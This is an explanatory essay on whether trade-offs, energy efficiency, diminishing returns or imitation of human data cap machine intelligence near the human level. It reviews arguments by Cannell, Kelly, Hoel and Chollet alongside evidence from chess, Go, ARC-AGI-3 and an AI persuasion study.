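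If Cannell is right, the brain uses its energy sensibly by running slowly. An equivalent machine a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and one a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. Packed into a skull, the 10-megawatt machine would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. He infers that by the time engineers match the brain, they will have made most of the possible improvements to ordinary chips, so machines will surpass it only gradually. He accepts, however, that the brain is probably inefficient at some tasks, such as multiplying large numbers.

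### The prize contest

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes more than 100 comments and names four winners. Gietelink Oldenziel chose them for their new technical arguments and did not try to decide who was right.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that when a device erases a bit, it can recover part of the energy that held the bit securely, so erasing even a very reliable bit need dissipate only the Landauer minimum. Cannell replied that brains and ordinary chips lose all of that energy, and that he had meant only computers of that kind.

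The wiring step has a more serious problem: physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A winner who writes as spxtr gave a more practical example. If 1 watt of signal enters a certain 100-metre coaxial cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat, but the cable can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), while the lowest figure from Cannell's model is about 10. Cannell answered that real devices with such cables lose 1 to 5 femtojoules, and that he had not proposed a minimum for every method of communication. The cable is also far too thick for a chip, but a minimum that came from thermodynamics would have to hold for thick cables too.

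Cannell's model does predict the losses in real chips fairly well. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, another winner, explains why this may be a coincidence. The energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a clear signal. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is much simpler, so the wires lose about half a million times more energy than necessary, or (500/0.7)². Byrnes describes several ways to avoid this but doubts any will be easy to manufacture.

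These objections defeat the claim that the laws of physics put the brain close to a limit. Cannell accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation", which makes his claim about engineering. It may well hold for near-future chips, but a new kind of switch or wire could overturn it. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it, though he described himself as a layman.

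### Using more power

Even if no machine could compute more per watt than a brain, a machine could still use more watts. A million times the brain's power is 20 megawatts, which many data centres already exceed. At the brain's efficiency, that power would support a million times as much computation. In the budget example, where ability is the square root of resources, this would raise every ability a thousandfold, though nobody knows what the real returns would be. *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that when circuits can get no smaller, builders can add more of them.

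Efficiency matters more for how many such machines the world could run. According to a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world's entire power supply of just under 5 terawatts would run about 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. Each would use a thousand times as much power as a brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost only $2 an hour, less than most workers in rich countries earn.

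When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, more than the top of his main range of estimates for the brain. It drew more power than a million brains, but the main obstacle was that nobody had the software to make it think as well as a person.

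## Whether the same trade-offs bind every kind of mind

A machine with a million times the brain's power would still have to divide that power among its abilities. Some sceptics conclude that no machine will surpass people in every ability, however much power it has. Their arguments depend on the strong reading of the premise about other thinkers, which is that any mind someone could build has roughly the same frontier as the human mind.

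### Could humans be at the maximum?

The technology writer Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that there are many separate kinds of thinking, which each species combines in its own way, rather than a single ladder of intelligence on which machines could climb past humans. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at much else. Kelly expects machines to be similarly uneven, because in engineering "You cannot optimize every dimension." He compares thinking with physical work, where after 200 years of industry some machine can beat a person at running, lifting or cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything.

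Kelly also asks why people assume that the limit of intelligence is far above their own. He argues that space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is probably finite too, and he knows of no evidence that humans are below the maximum.

But a finite quantity can still far exceed the human level. Nothing travels faster than light, which is about 24 million times faster than the fastest sprinter. Kelly also undermines his own suggestion when he describes human intelligence as a very specific kind that evolved for survival on this planet and sits in a corner of the space of possible minds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that corner also contained the best possible mind for mathematics or engineering.

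Kelly's claim about materials creates a similar problem. He argues that a silicon mind could not think like a human in real time, because a computation that is quick in one material may be very slow in another. If so, a silicon mind would find different things easy and difficult. Its trade-offs would differ from ours, and we could infer little from the human compromise about how good it could be.

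The comparison with physical machines is also weaker than it looks. A crane has to be heavy to lift safely and a racing car has to be light, so a machine that did both jobs would do both badly. But a chess program takes up some storage on a computer without making the translation program stored next to it any worse.

### The no free lunch theorem

Sceptics often support Kelly's maxim with a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns a finite set of points, each of which has one of a finite number of values. A problem gives a value to every point. A search method looks at one point at a time and can use the values it has already seen to choose the next. For any two methods a and b that never look at the same point twice, and any number of looks m,

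Σ P(v | f, m, a) = Σ P(v | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible problem f, and v is any sequence of m values. In other words, if all problems count equally, every method has the same chance of seeing any given sequence. No measure of success that depends only on those values can then favour one method over another.

With two points, A and B, and two values, 0 and 1, there are only four problems.

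| Value at A | Value at B | Seen by looking at A first | Seen by looking at B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four sequences, once each. After a single look, both methods have found a 1 in two problems out of four. The only other methods are random mixtures of these two, because only one point remains after the first look. This proves the theorem for two points. Larger cases work for the same reason. When every problem counts equally, the values already seen give no information about the others.

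The result can disappear if some problems are more common than others. Suppose 1 stands for food, and the problem with food only at A occurs 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An animal that looks at A first finds food immediately 80 per cent of the time, while one that looks at B first does so 20 per cent of the time. The two methods still tie whenever "food only at A" and "food only at B" are equally common, but nothing guarantees that in a real world.

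Averaging equally over all problems also means averaging mostly over noise. If a problem assigns one of two values to each of 100 points, there are 2^100 possible problems. Programs of 50 bits or fewer can generate less than one in 500 trillion of them, because the rest have too little pattern for such a short description. A brilliant scientist would do no better than chance on most of these problems, but the problems people care about, such as predicting the weather or understanding a sentence, do have patterns. The theorem therefore can't be used to rank humans against other minds on the problems of one world.

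The theorem also doesn't limit a mind with more resources, because it compares methods that take the same number of looks. In the table, a method finds a 1 in half of the problems with one look and in three-quarters with two, so a mind that can look twice does better even on the average the theorem uses.

Writers have used the theorem to support opposite conclusions. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel cited it in 2017 to argue against superintelligence. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, cites it as a guarantee that humans are weak at problems their ancestors never faced. Humans may well be weak at such problems, but the theorem does not address how people perform.

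### Hoel's looser principle

Hoel did not want to rely directly on the theorem because he knew it depends on its assumptions. He treated it as one example of a broader principle that adapting to one set of problems handicaps a mind on others. His analogy is a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the creatures that live there. It would have to survive more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, divide faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but nobody could build it. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, tells funny stories, bluffs at poker and factors enormous numbers.

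The analogy sets a much higher standard than surpassing humans. We can compare three kinds of mind using the earlier example of ten abilities, each equal to the square root of the units it receives.

| Mind | Total units | Best ability | Other nine abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like generalist | 500 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Specialist | 500 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Larger generalist | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The larger generalist loses to each specialist at that specialist's speciality, so it is not a superorganism, but it still beats the human-like mind by 41 per cent at everything. Hoel's principle can therefore rule out a mind that surpasses all possible specialists without ruling out one that surpasses us.

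*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog reply to Kelly and Hoel, uses the analogy against them. Human civilisation comes fairly close to being a superorganism. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive conditions that would kill us, but people could remove every tardigrade from a square kilometre if they wanted to, and tardigrades could not do the same to people. This is not a fair comparison between individuals, because a civilisation has many members with different skills, but machines could also work in groups.

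Hoel's evidence came partly from artificial systems. Networks trained on one task did badly on others, which he called implicit proof of the principle. None of the game-playing programs in one study did well on the full range of games. He has since acknowledged that individual systems can do very well at many tasks without the switching between separate modules that he had described. He now expects to see human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

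This concession matters more than Hoel allows. If newer systems can learn many tasks without much loss, the earlier failures came from how people built and trained the earlier systems, not from a law that applies to every mind. His principle remains plausible for a mind already on its frontier, where extra skill at one task requires taking resources from another, but it does not establish where that frontier is.

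### When tasks compete for capacity

In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) also set aside the no free lunch theorem, because the tasks found in nature are not equally likely. They ask when limited capacity creates trade-offs between tasks.

Their simplest example is an agent in a row of cells that contains two rewards. If both rewards are to its right, it can collect them by always moving right. If there is one on each side, it has to change direction, and choosing between the two actions takes one bit of information. An agent with less capacity can pursue one reward only at the expense of the other.

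A related calculation shows how the conflict fades. Suppose the agent has to set off left or right, each is correct half the time, and it can keep only R bits of information about which. By a standard result in information theory, the lowest possible error rate e satisfies

R = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| Capacity in bits | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
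| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |

An agent with no information gets worse at finding the right-hand goal by as much as it gets better at finding the left-hand one. One bit of information removes this trade-off, because the agent can then find both goals every time.

In the full model, the agent starts at the centre of a grid of nine cells and can move up, down, left or right. Its goal appears in one of two outer cells, and it receives a signal showing which. Turner and colleagues limit how much the agent's internal picture of this world can contain, so that at low capacity it has to treat different situations as the same. They then calculate

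D(R) = the smallest average difference between the agent's choices and the ideal ones, using at most R bits

The complexity of a task is the smallest R for which D(R) is zero. They also prove that the agent's loss of reward cannot exceed √D(R)/(√2(1 − γ)²), where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. This bound is loose. When γ is 0.9, total reward cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when D(R) is below 0.02.

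Tasks conflict most when they require different actions in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. With goals in opposite corners, the hardest pair, an agent with very little capacity wanders almost at random. Goals at opposite edges are simpler. One bit is nearly enough for them, since the agent only has to know whether to go up or down, but performance drops sharply below that. Goals in neighbouring corners are more complex than goals at opposite edges, yet an agent with little capacity does better on them because some of the same moves lead towards both. This agrees with Musslick and Cohen's explanation, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, of why people struggle to do several things at once.

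Limited capacity does not always produce specialists. When one goal is closer or more common, the agent concentrates on it. When the goals are equally good, it hedges by moving towards each half the time. It hedges partly because Turner and colleagues' measure of error penalises an agent very heavily for never taking an action that the ideal agent would take. If one goal is correct 70 per cent of the time, an agent that heads for it 70 per cent of the time sets off correctly only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always heads for it is right 70 per cent of the time.

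The model supports the sceptics' claim that finite minds face conflicts between tasks, and it assumes little about how a mind works. It also supports their opponents, since an agent with enough capacity performs well on all the tasks. Turner and colleagues connect this to Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that human intelligence arose from a general increase in capacity. The human level of capacity is not special in the model, and more capacity never makes the agent worse.

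### Chollet's rounder ball

Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills makes a natural limit more plausible, because an efficiency can have a maximum. Towell quotes a post in which Chollet compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. Towell takes him to mean that humans are already close to this point.

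Nobody has measured how close people come to the best possible learning efficiency, so we don't know how much room remains. A perfect learner would be only 11 per cent better than people if they learn with 90 per cent of that efficiency, but ten times better if they learn with 10 per cent. Towell identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run it, so we cannot just compare a person's score with the ideal. People do learn some things from very few examples, but this shows only that they learn well compared with the animals and machines we know, not that they are near the limit.

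Chollet treats speed, working memory and recall as separate from intelligence. He accepts that machines will have advantages in them, but says these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools." He goes further in an earlier essay, which *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes. There he describes the brain as one module in a larger system of bodies, tools and culture, and writes, "We are our tools." He also argues in that essay that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence.

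Tools do give people many of a machine's abilities, but the person can still slow the whole system down. If a person does a share h of the work and tools do the rest s times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When a person does a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast tools make the whole job only ten times faster. A machine that could also do the person's share would not have this limit.

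Towell makes a similar point about memory. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can think about only a few at once and may never notice a pattern that depends on all of them. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among many parts. Towell overstates how fixed the human limit is, since experts can work with much more material in subjects they know well. Chollet could also reply that AlphaFold is one of our tools, but if everything a tool achieves counts as a human achievement, then it is true by definition that no tool can surpass us.

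### Specialists that can keep learning

One can accept nearly everything Kelly says about trade-offs and still expect machines to surpass people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) regard humans as specialists in the skills that helped our ancestors survive. We find walking easy and chess hard, although chess is far easier to program. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because ordinary computers play much better.

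They propose that researchers stop aiming for general intelligence and build systems that can quickly learn to beat people at any important task, including tasks that people cannot do at all. They argue that a system with finite energy can do a few tasks well, but would have almost no energy for each task if it had to cover infinitely many.

That argument works against a mind that is good at literally everything, but much less well against one that is good at many useful tasks, because a mind can use the same knowledge for several tasks. In the earlier case, a network needed 100 examples to learn about colours and 20 more for each task that used them. It would need 300 examples to learn ten such tasks if it reused its knowledge of colours, but 1,200 if it had to learn about colours separately for each task. Goldfeder and colleagues in effect rely on such reuse, since they want systems to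 start with broad knowledge of the world and then specialise quickly.

Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. They argue that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of these resources and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Neither position supports the argument that humans are hard to exceed. If people are specialists, a machine may surpass them outside their speciality. If they are general and limited only by time and memory, a machine with more of both should do better.

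Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have uneven abilities, and they call this "strange" intelligence because the pattern differs from the one we know in people. A machine might write good proofs but fail at something a child can do. That failure is due to a trade-off only if improving the weak skill would make the proofs worse.

### Ways around human trade-offs

The most direct reply to the sceptics is that a mind with more resources can have more of every ability. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* points out that a person has one brain of fixed capacity, a short life in which to learn, and limited means of sharing what they know. Engineers, however, can add processors to a machine and copy everything it has learned to another.

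Some limits do apply to every mind, as a commenter on the blog reply to Kelly and Hoel points out. But minds bound by the same limit can still differ enormously in speed. Sorting 1,000 items by comparing two at a time provably takes at least about 8,530 comparisons for some orderings. A person who makes one comparison a second would need almost two and a half hours to make that many, while a computer that makes a billion a second would need less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

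A machine could also drop abilities that people cannot do without. According to the blog reply, evolution shaped human minds for reproduction, social life and the demands of a body, so an artificial mind has plenty it could give up. In the square-root model, freeing nine-tenths of the budget for the remaining abilities makes them 3.2 times as high. But this gain comes only once, and it may be smaller than it appears because people use abilities such as spatial vision in abstract reasoning. Dropping abilities is also a form of specialisation, so it uses Hoel's principle rather than refuting it.

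Some minds might ease a trade-off by switching between modes. The blog reply notes that if a good memory interferes with creativity, a person can do little about it, while a machine might turn one process down when it needs the other. A mind with a fixed, even split of 100 units between memory and reasoning scores 7.07 in each. A mind that can give all 100 units to whichever it is using reaches 10 in each, though never in both at once. Even if it loses a quarter of its time to switching, it averages 7.5.

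Switching does not help with a task that needs both abilities at once, such as reasoning about facts while recalling them. It also requires a mind to judge correctly which mode it needs. Turner and colleagues' agent cannot reassign its capacity in this way, so their model does not test the idea. People already do something similar when they pay attention, and how much further a machine could take it is an engineering question.

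### Diminishing returns

The sceptics' best answer is that larger budgets may help much less than people expect. Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading believer in rapid progress, for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that it advances one level at a time and each new level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes a similar claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it."

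The amount of extra budget that a better mind needs depends enormously on the form of the returns.

| Ability equals | Budget needed for 10% more ability | Budget needed for twice the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of budget | 1.21 times | 4 times |
| Fourth root of budget | 1.46 times | 16 times |
| Logarithm (base 10) of budget, starting from 10 billion units | 10 times | 10 billion times |

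If returns are logarithmic, a mind twice as able as ours might be out of reach even though no law forbids it. The argument from trade-offs would then mostly hold, because a modest lead over people would take a lot of resources and a large lead in most abilities would be impossible in practice.

But "twice the ability" has no clear meaning without a natural unit, as *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues. Chess ratings measure how often one player beats another. Suppose each doubling of a program's computing adds 50 rating points. This logarithmic return can look small relative to the computing added, yet after eight doublings, or 256 times the computing, the program would be 400 points stronger. Under the standard formula, it would score about 91 per cent against its original version.

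Diminishing returns also apply both below and above the human level. They make exceeding people harder than matching them only in the sense that they make every improvement harder than the one before. To argue for a barrier near the human level, the sceptics would need evidence that returns fall suddenly there.

Another reason Kelly expects disappointing returns is that thinking cannot replace experiments. Cells take time to grow, and even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would need a collider to learn anything new about some particles. He is right that the need for experiments would slow science down. It limits what any mind can discover in a given time, but a better mind could still choose more informative experiments and learn more from each result.

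### Coordination and competition

Larger minds may also become harder to hold together. Hoel, who studied ways of measuring when a system breaks into separate parts, argues that large integrated systems are hard to make, especially ones that perform many functions. A simple model shows why. Let each of n parts add 1 unit of output, and let every pair of parts use up c units in coordinating:

output = n − c × n(n − 1)/2

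| Number of parts | Output when c = 0.01 | Output when c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 95.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 180.1 |
| 1,000 | below 0 | 500.5 |

When c is 0.01, growing beyond about 100 parts lowers the system's output, and more hardware alone cannot remove that limit. But reducing the effort of coordination to a tenth raises both the best size and the highest output about tenfold. Builders can also avoid connecting every pair. If each part deals with only ten others, the system loses 5 per cent of its output at any size when c is 0.01, although distant parts then share less information.

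People coordinate by speaking and writing, which is slow, and each person has to learn the same basics from scratch. The blog reply to Kelly and Hoel treats this as a major inefficiency that a machine could avoid by linking its parts directly. It may be right, but the parts would still have to agree on what matters and notice when one of them is wrong.

The remaining argument is that specialists will always beat a general mind. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people will abandon systems that are too expensive or inaccurate in favour of ones that suit the task better. Hoel wrote that in competition between humans and machines, "it's the generalists who are being replaced."

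That is an odd defence of human intelligence, since humans are the generalists. If specialised machines beat people at one task after another, people will have lost their lead even if no single machine beats them at everything. One general mind can also match a group of specialists. In the square-root model, ten specialists with 500 units each reach 22.4 in their own abilities, and so does one mind that divides 5,000 units evenly among all ten. The group has an advantage if only the specialist in use consumes power, but a single system could gain the same advantage by switching off the parts it isn't using.

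The harder problem is work that crosses specialities, such as designing a drug that is effective, safe and cheap to make. People now decide which specialist to consult and combine the answers, which may conflict. According to the blog reply, they will eventually want a machine to do this, because the specialists' results will become too complicated for anyone to follow. One commenter on the reply suspects that such a machine would be a huge collection of partly specialised systems that people would have to improve separately. Progress would then be gradual, with no sudden leap when a machine passes the human level, but the commenter accepts that such machines would still overtake people.

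## What machines show about a barrier at the human level

If machines had roughly the same frontier as people, engineers could improve them quickly while there was human performance to copy, but progress should slow near the level of the best people. From then on, improving one ability should also make others worse.

Progress can also appear to slow because of the test used to measure it. A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly can gain only three more points, whatever people score. To test for a barrier, we need scales that continue past the best human, such as chess ratings. Developers have also used far more computing power each year, so steady progress does not show that every step is equally easy. But the strong reading requires a barrier that more computing power cannot overcome.

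### How fast machines cross the human range

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a "village idiot" and Einstein are very close in the space of brain designs, since their brains have the same parts, and that a chimpanzee is much further from either. On this view, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range should soon pass the top. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that machines took decades to cross that range in several games.

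AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses dates that Katja Grace collected. It begins in 1957, when a program played at about the level of a human beginner. In 2006, the program Rybka reached a rating above Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest any person has achieved.

| Period | Rating of the best program | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 2006 | 800 to 2,902 | 43 |
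| 2006 to 2020 | 2,902 to 3,558 | 47 |

On these figures, chess programs improved slightly faster after passing the best human players than before. By the standard formula, the best program of 2020 would score about 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak. The early ratings are unreliable, as Grace warns, and the later ones come mostly from programs playing each other, so the exact rates mean little. But the programs clearly did not stall near the human level.

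Go has a similar history. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, so programs took at least 30 years to cross the range from beginner to top player. That October, DeepMind revealed a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke, a lead of about 360 rating points.

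Yudkowsky's picture fits the end of this history better than the beginning. Scott Alexander notes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, but that six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Progress on other tasks was quicker throughout. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

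Alexander considers several reasons why the range of human ability might be so wide when human brains are so alike. One is harmful mutations. Another is that people play chess with brains that evolved for something else, like a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft and who has to build a calculator out of blocks. Small differences in how well people use their brains for chess could then lead to large differences in how well they play.

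This dispute is about how wide the range of human ability is, and neither side's position depends on a barrier at the top of that range. A slow crossing suggests that machines may take years to go from mediocre to expert performance, but not that they will stop improving once they reach expert level.

A computer can examine far more moves in a board game than a person can, so board games may be a special case. But Steve Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, thinks machines usually overtake people by doing a task in a different way. If he is right, the trade-offs in human cognition have little relevance to how capable machines can become.

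Broader tests are harder to interpret. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places people and models on one scale for technical and scientific tests. It estimates that the best models passed average people in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and specialists in May 2025, and will match top performers around October 2027. But the dates come from fitting a straight line to the models' scores, which cannot show a slowdown. Most of the human groups also have only two to four scores each. The lab's later *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates four kinds of skill and finds no sign of slowing in recent progress, although it has scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test and test-taker.

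### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tested about 500 members of the public on the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Models are scored on how few actions they take as well as on whether they complete the level, so a model that solves a level by trying everything scores badly.

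When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, its paper reported that the best model scored less than 1 per cent. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra in September, depending on the "harness", the software that connects the model to the game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
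|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had used different harnesses. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described similar changes for Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level,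 but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all use it. The adapter may be fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Either way, a low score can reflect poor access to memory rather than a limit on reasoning.

The score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so action counts are a better measure of whether a machine surpasses people. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 52 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The result is some evidence against Chollet's suggestion that human learning is already close to the most efficient possible.

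He has two good replies, though. The baseline is the median member of the public, so the best human players might still beat Astra. His definition of intelligence also corrects for prior knowledge and experience, and Astra had an enormous amount of both before its first game. Astra was also much more expensive, at between about $17,000 and $50,000 for a full set of runs, while human participants earned roughly $13 per game attempted.

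### Persuading people

Persuasion has no maximum that people already reach, and it is much less clearly defined than a game. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a person or an AI. They measured each persuader's effect relative to the change in ratings among people who had only chatted about a non-political topic.

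| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved so little that it could have been chance. The coached debaters beat ordinary people by 5 points, and the AI beat the coached debaters by another 4. Performance does not seem to bunch up just above the level of the best humans.

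The AI won by producing more text. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, so it may have argued no better than they did per word. A defender of the trade-off argument can accept this, because the argument is compatible with a mind that makes the same compromises as a human mind but works faster.

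The number of factual claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, so the test doesn't measure good reasoning. Among people contacted again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. But the conversations were entirely in text, which may not suit canvassers who are used to speaking to people.

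### The cap from human examples

Machines might also slow down near the human level because of how they learn. A language model begins by learning to predict what people write, and an excellent prediction of a mediocre chess player includes the player's mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make this precise. If k experts contribute equally to the training data, a perfect imitator gives answer y to question x with probability

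f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i would give that answer. The imitator's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. This cap would exist even if human performance were terrible, so it is no evidence that people are near an optimum.

The imitator can outperform its teachers by always giving its most probable answer instead of choosing at random according to the probabilities. Suppose it learns from three players who each find the best move half the time and otherwise make a mistake the others don't make. The imitator gives the best move a probability of 50 per cent and each mistake about 17 per cent. Choosing at random, it would be right half the time, like the players, but if it picks the most probable move, it is always right. Like averaging in statistics, this method removes errors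 that differ between players but keeps those they share. If all three players make the same mistake 60 per cent of the time, the most probable move is always wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on records of online chess games, which included the moves and results but not the rules. When they almost always chose their most probable move, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. For the first model, that 500-point lead means scoring roughly 95 per cent against the best players in its training data. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data. So averaging can make a model better than every player it learned from, but in this experiment it did not take any model beyond a fairly ordinary level of chess.

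A model can also combine the knowledge of experts in different fields. If one expert is reliable on medicine and another on law, and each guesses randomly outside their own subject, a model trained on their answers can learn the right answers in both subjects. This may be why models did so well so early on tests of scientific knowledge, which cover more fields than any one person can know.

The version of AlphaGo that won 89 games out of 100 learned without human teachers, only by playing against itself. At each move it looked ahead from the moves that seemed promising, which usually led to a better choice than its first guess. It then adjusted its first guesses to match those choices and learned to predict the winner. In the same work, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a similar network on human games, and it was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at winning.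 Self-play works well in Go because the rules are known and every game has a winner, which is not true of most human work.

Training on checkable answers extends the idea to subjects such as mathematics. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this had raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, without using worked solutions written by people at that stage. But later that year Yang Yue and colleagues found that models without such training could solve as many problems or more, given hundreds of attempts at each. The training may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable rather than adding new ones.

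More recent results are harder to explain in that way. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. If so, its training data cannot have contained a proof to copy. But the method needs answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warns that progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much. If progress in those subjects slows near the human level, the lack of a reliable way to check answers will be a more likely cause than any excellence of the human mind.

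### When more thinking or reading hurts

Some language models do worse when they reason for longer. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple questions containing irrelevant details. One question asked how many fruits there were, given an apple, an orange and a 61 per cent probability that the apple was a particular variety. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often such details distracted them. When asked to predict students' grades from their habits, some models that reasoned for longer relied less on hours of study and more on facts that mattered less. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

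Each problem has a best amount of reasoning, as in the earlier model of someone who stays on one goal for too long, and for counting two fruits it is very small. Having a best amount does not limit how well a better mind could do. The effect of more reasoning can also be irregular. With the standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none, then improved steadily as effort increased.

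Long inputs also reduce accuracy. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with questions that share no key words with the answer. A model might have to work out who had been to Dresden from a sentence about someone who lives next to the Semper Opera House. When the surrounding text reached about 24,000 words, most models scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99 per cent to 70.

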